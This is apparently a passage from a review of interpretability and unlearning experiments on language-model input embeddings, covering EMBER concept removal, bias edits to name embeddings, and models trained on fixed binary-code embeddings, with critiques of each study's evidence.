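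The researchers conclude that the topology of the embeddings directly affects the model's behaviour. Some link was certain, since the prompts differed in only one token and the model receives that token only as an embedding. But they didn't change any embeddings, so similar embeddings may not be what makes the responses similar, and training could have produced both. They also have a theorem that responses typically preserve the topology of the embeddings. They expect this to include clusters, but they checked only dimension. They acknowledge that distances can change dramatically, so tokens with close embeddings might not have close responses.

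### Moving one token at a time

Changing an embedding gives stronger evidence, because the prompt and the rest of the model can stay the same. Kozlowski and colleagues did this with the directions they found in Gemma 3, such as the one from cruel to kind. They moved a word's embedding along one of these directions by 35% of the embedding's length, then rescaled it to its original length. If the direction is at right angles to the embedding, this turns the embedding by about 19 degrees. Before and after the edit, they asked the model which of two opposites it associated more with the word, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They used ten pairs of opposites for each direction and asked about each pair in both orders.

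Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to associate it with kindness. Across the 28 scales, the size of such side effects was proportional to the cosine similarity between the direction of the edited scale and that of the affected scale. This is good evidence that the model uses these directions. A change on the edited scale alone would be weaker evidence, because the direction comes from the same pairs of words that the model chooses between. The edit makes the embeddings of "winter" and "beautiful" slightly more similar, which could by itself make the model more likely to answer "beautiful".

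The experiment provides little evidence about clusters, however, because "winter" can be moved along a direction whether or not it has close neighbours. The researchers didn't test whether the effect depends on those neighbours.

### Removing a concept from the embeddings

In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) edited the embeddings of dozens of tokens at once. Their method, EMBER, is meant to make a model forget a concept, such as Harry Potter, by changing only the model's input embeddings. They collected 300 sentences about the concept from Wikipedia and 300 about other things, and took the embeddings of all the tokens in them. They approximated each embedding as a weighted sum of shared directions, using 100 directions for Gemma-2-2B and 200 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each direction could have a non-zero weight for only 1% of the tokens.

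Next, they looked for directions that belong to the concept. A direction qualified if its average weight was more than twice as large for tokens found only in the concept sentences as for tokens found only in the others, and if another language model judged that its tokens fitted the concept. On average, about two directions per concept qualified in Gemma and three in Llama. The edit to a token's embedding e is then

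e − δ Σᵢ yᵢzᵢ,

where the zᵢ are the chosen directions, the yᵢ are the token's weights on them, and δ sets the strength. At δ = 1, the edit subtracts exactly the part of the embedding that the method assigns to the concept. It changed at most 86 tokens per concept in Gemma and 174 in Llama.

Suslik and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would score 25%. As controls, they added random noise to the same tokens or replaced their embeddings with the average embedding of the vocabulary. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 18 concepts.

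| Edit | Gemma, concept | Gemma, similar topics | Llama, concept | Llama, similar topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.3 | 89.2 | 84.4 | 92.4 |
| EMBER | 49.4 | 86.4 | 45.8 | 85.4 |
| Random noise | 62.2 | 87.6 | 76.9 | 90.6 |
| Average embedding | 62.8 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 88.4 |

EMBER removed about half of Gemma's above-chance score on the concept and about two thirds of Llama's. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by only 0.5 points for Gemma and 1.4 for Llama. The researchers tuned the strength of the noise over the same range as EMBER's, so the difference in results suggests that the edit's direction matters, not just its size.

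In the last row, all the edited tokens have the same average embedding, so nothing in their embeddings distinguishes them, yet the models answered more questions correctly than after EMBER. This is surprising if EMBER works only by removing information. EMBER probably overshoots. Suslik and colleagues chose δ separately for each concept from values between 0.5 and 200, and the effect grew rapidly up to about 50. At that strength the edit pushes tokens far past zero in the opposite direction, which may push the model toward wrong answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these directions affect the models' answers, but weaker evidence of how much knowledge the embeddings contain.

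EMBER helped most when combined with RMU and CRISP, two methods that make a model forget by changing its internal layers. Suslik and colleagues tested how easily the knowledge came back by training the edited models on text that covered the concept but left out the answers to the test questions.

| Accuracy on the concept after retraining | Without EMBER | With EMBER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, RMU | 56% | 47% |
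| Gemma, CRISP | 55% | 42% |
| Llama, RMU | 70% | 47% |
| Llama, CRISP | 76% | 52% |

Intact embeddings therefore seem to help the layers recover a concept. But when the models had to write their own answers, adding EMBER to RMU or CRISP raised accuracy on the concept by about 4 to 8 points before any retraining. Accuracy on similar topics rose by 11 to 27 points, so the combined edits did less damage overall but erased less of the concept in this format.

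Side effects depended on how closely a word was tied to the concept. After an edit to Llama's embeddings and internal layers to remove Valentine's Day, the model still described the scent of a rose correctly. But when asked to define "romance", it wrote about a musical style instead of an emotion, and when asked for a romantic film, it got stuck repeating itself. Gemma lost its knowledge of Harry Potter but could still answer a question about Prince Harry. Incoherent answers were also more common for concept-specific words after edits that didn't change the embeddings, so EMBER isn't their only cause.

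The tokens that EMBER edits share a direction, but they don't have to be close together. "Hogwarts" and "wand" could both have a Harry Potter component and still have quite different neighbours. Like the experiment with "winter", this one shows that models use directions in the embedding matrix, but it doesn't show that they use clusters.

### Replacing a whole group

Khatir and colleagues edited groups that they had found by community detection. For the communities of Indian and Pakistani names in two sizes of ALBERT and two of T5, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the embeddings. They then replaced each name's embedding with a random draw from a normal distribution with the same mean and 70% of the standard deviation. The names stayed in the same region but lost their individual positions.

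To measure ethnic bias, they turned questions about nationality from a standard test into sentences with a blank, and discarded those on which the original model was already fair. The edited model gave the biased answer a lower probability than the original did on 72% to 76% of the remaining sentences, depending on which model was edited, and a higher probability on the rest.

Khatir and colleagues describe this as a reduction in bias of 44% to 52%, but those figures are the differences between the two shares. A tiny improvement counts as much as a large one, so the figures don't measure how much the bias shrank. The choice of sentences also favours the edited model. The original model leaned towards the biased answer in all of them, so an edit that only stopped the model from recognising the names would probably look like an improvement. The edit might also have introduced new bias in the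 discarded sentences. Applying the same edit to an unrelated group, or adding noise to the names regardless of group, would show whether the group itself matters.

They also trained the models to label parts of speech, to check that the edited names still worked as names. Accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, and the original and edited models agreed on 90% to 94% of the labels. This is a fairly easy test for a name, because the surrounding words often show that a noun belongs there.

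In an appendix, Khatir and colleagues describe replacing every token's embedding in the base version of ALBERT with the midpoint of its community. "James", "John" and "Alex" might then all have the same embedding. After fine-tuning, the model's scores rose slightly on all eight tasks the paper reports from GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tests. On the harder SuperGLUE, the changes ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of nearly 11. The differences between embeddings within a community therefore seem unnecessary for these tasks.

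Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to treating groups as units, but how much it shows depends on the size of the groups. Giving a single embedding to each of ALBERT's smallest communities, which are mostly forms of one word, would lose little information, but doing so for its eight largest would erase nearly all of it. The paper doesn't state which division the researchers used or whether fine-tuning could move the merged embeddings apart again. It also doesn't compare the result with merging random groups of the same sizes. If merging random groups did much more damage, that would be evidence that the model can work with the groups alone.

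### Learning language from fixed embeddings

A 2025 experiment tested whether a model needs learned groups in its input embeddings. The embeddings were pictures of the tokens' characters, compressed with PCA and kept fixed during training. The models still learned to write coherent text, and they scored higher on MMLU than models of the same design with trainable embeddings.

A t-SNE plot of the fixed embeddings showed prominent groups that corresponded to the number of characters in a token. These groups are an artefact of making every picture the same size. Longer tokens filled more of the picture with ink, and PCA captured this difference as a major source of variance. The researchers compared this plot with one of Mistral Nemo's learned embeddings, which shows only loose groups in a mostly uniform cloud. The embeddings with no learned meaning therefore had the clearer groups. Mistral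 Nemo is a separate model with its own vocabulary, so a plot of the trainable twin would have been a better comparison.

Pictures of characters contain some useful information, because "run" and "running" look alike. But models also learned when the pictures were random black and white pixels, although they took 5 to 10 times as long.

In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*, Bochkov (2026) used even simpler embeddings. Each token's embedding is its number in the vocabulary, written as 16 binary digits and repeated to fill the model's input. Tokens 4 and 5 differ in one digit, and so do tokens 4 and 32,772, so tokens that are close together in this space don't necessarily have anything in common. Over three training runs, the average perplexity was 2.36 with these codes and 2.44 with learned embeddings. Perplexity here measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower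 is better; t-SNE has a different setting of the same name. Both values are surprisingly low for models with about half a billion parameters, so the comparison is probably more informative than the values themselves.

At a larger scale, models with learned embeddings did better. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, Bochkov (2026) trained models with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

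| Test | Guessing | Learned embeddings | Binary codes | Codes scaled to equal length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 25 | 57.8 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 50 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 71.5 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | – | 47.7 | 42.8 | 44.5 |

The learned embeddings add about 100 million parameters, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap. A model with binary codes and an extra layer, which made up about two thirds of the difference in parameters, scored only 52.9% on HellaSwag. Each design was trained only once, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. All the models scored close to guessing on MMLU, and Bochkov cautions that similar scores at that level are weak evidence that a model has kept an ability.

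The leading digits of a token's code carry some information about the token's frequency, because byte pair encoding usually numbers tokens in the order it creates them, and it merges frequent pairs first. Bochkov also trained a model on codes with the digits scrambled by a fixed rule, so that no single digit revealed much about frequency. That model scored 51.4% on HellaSwag, only one point below the model with the original codes.

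These results show that a model can learn language without semantic groups in its input embeddings. A model with learned embeddings may still use such groups, and the edits to Gemma and Llama suggest that models rely on at least some of what their embeddings contain. The models with binary codes also had an ordinary trainable output matrix, where related tokens could still form groups.
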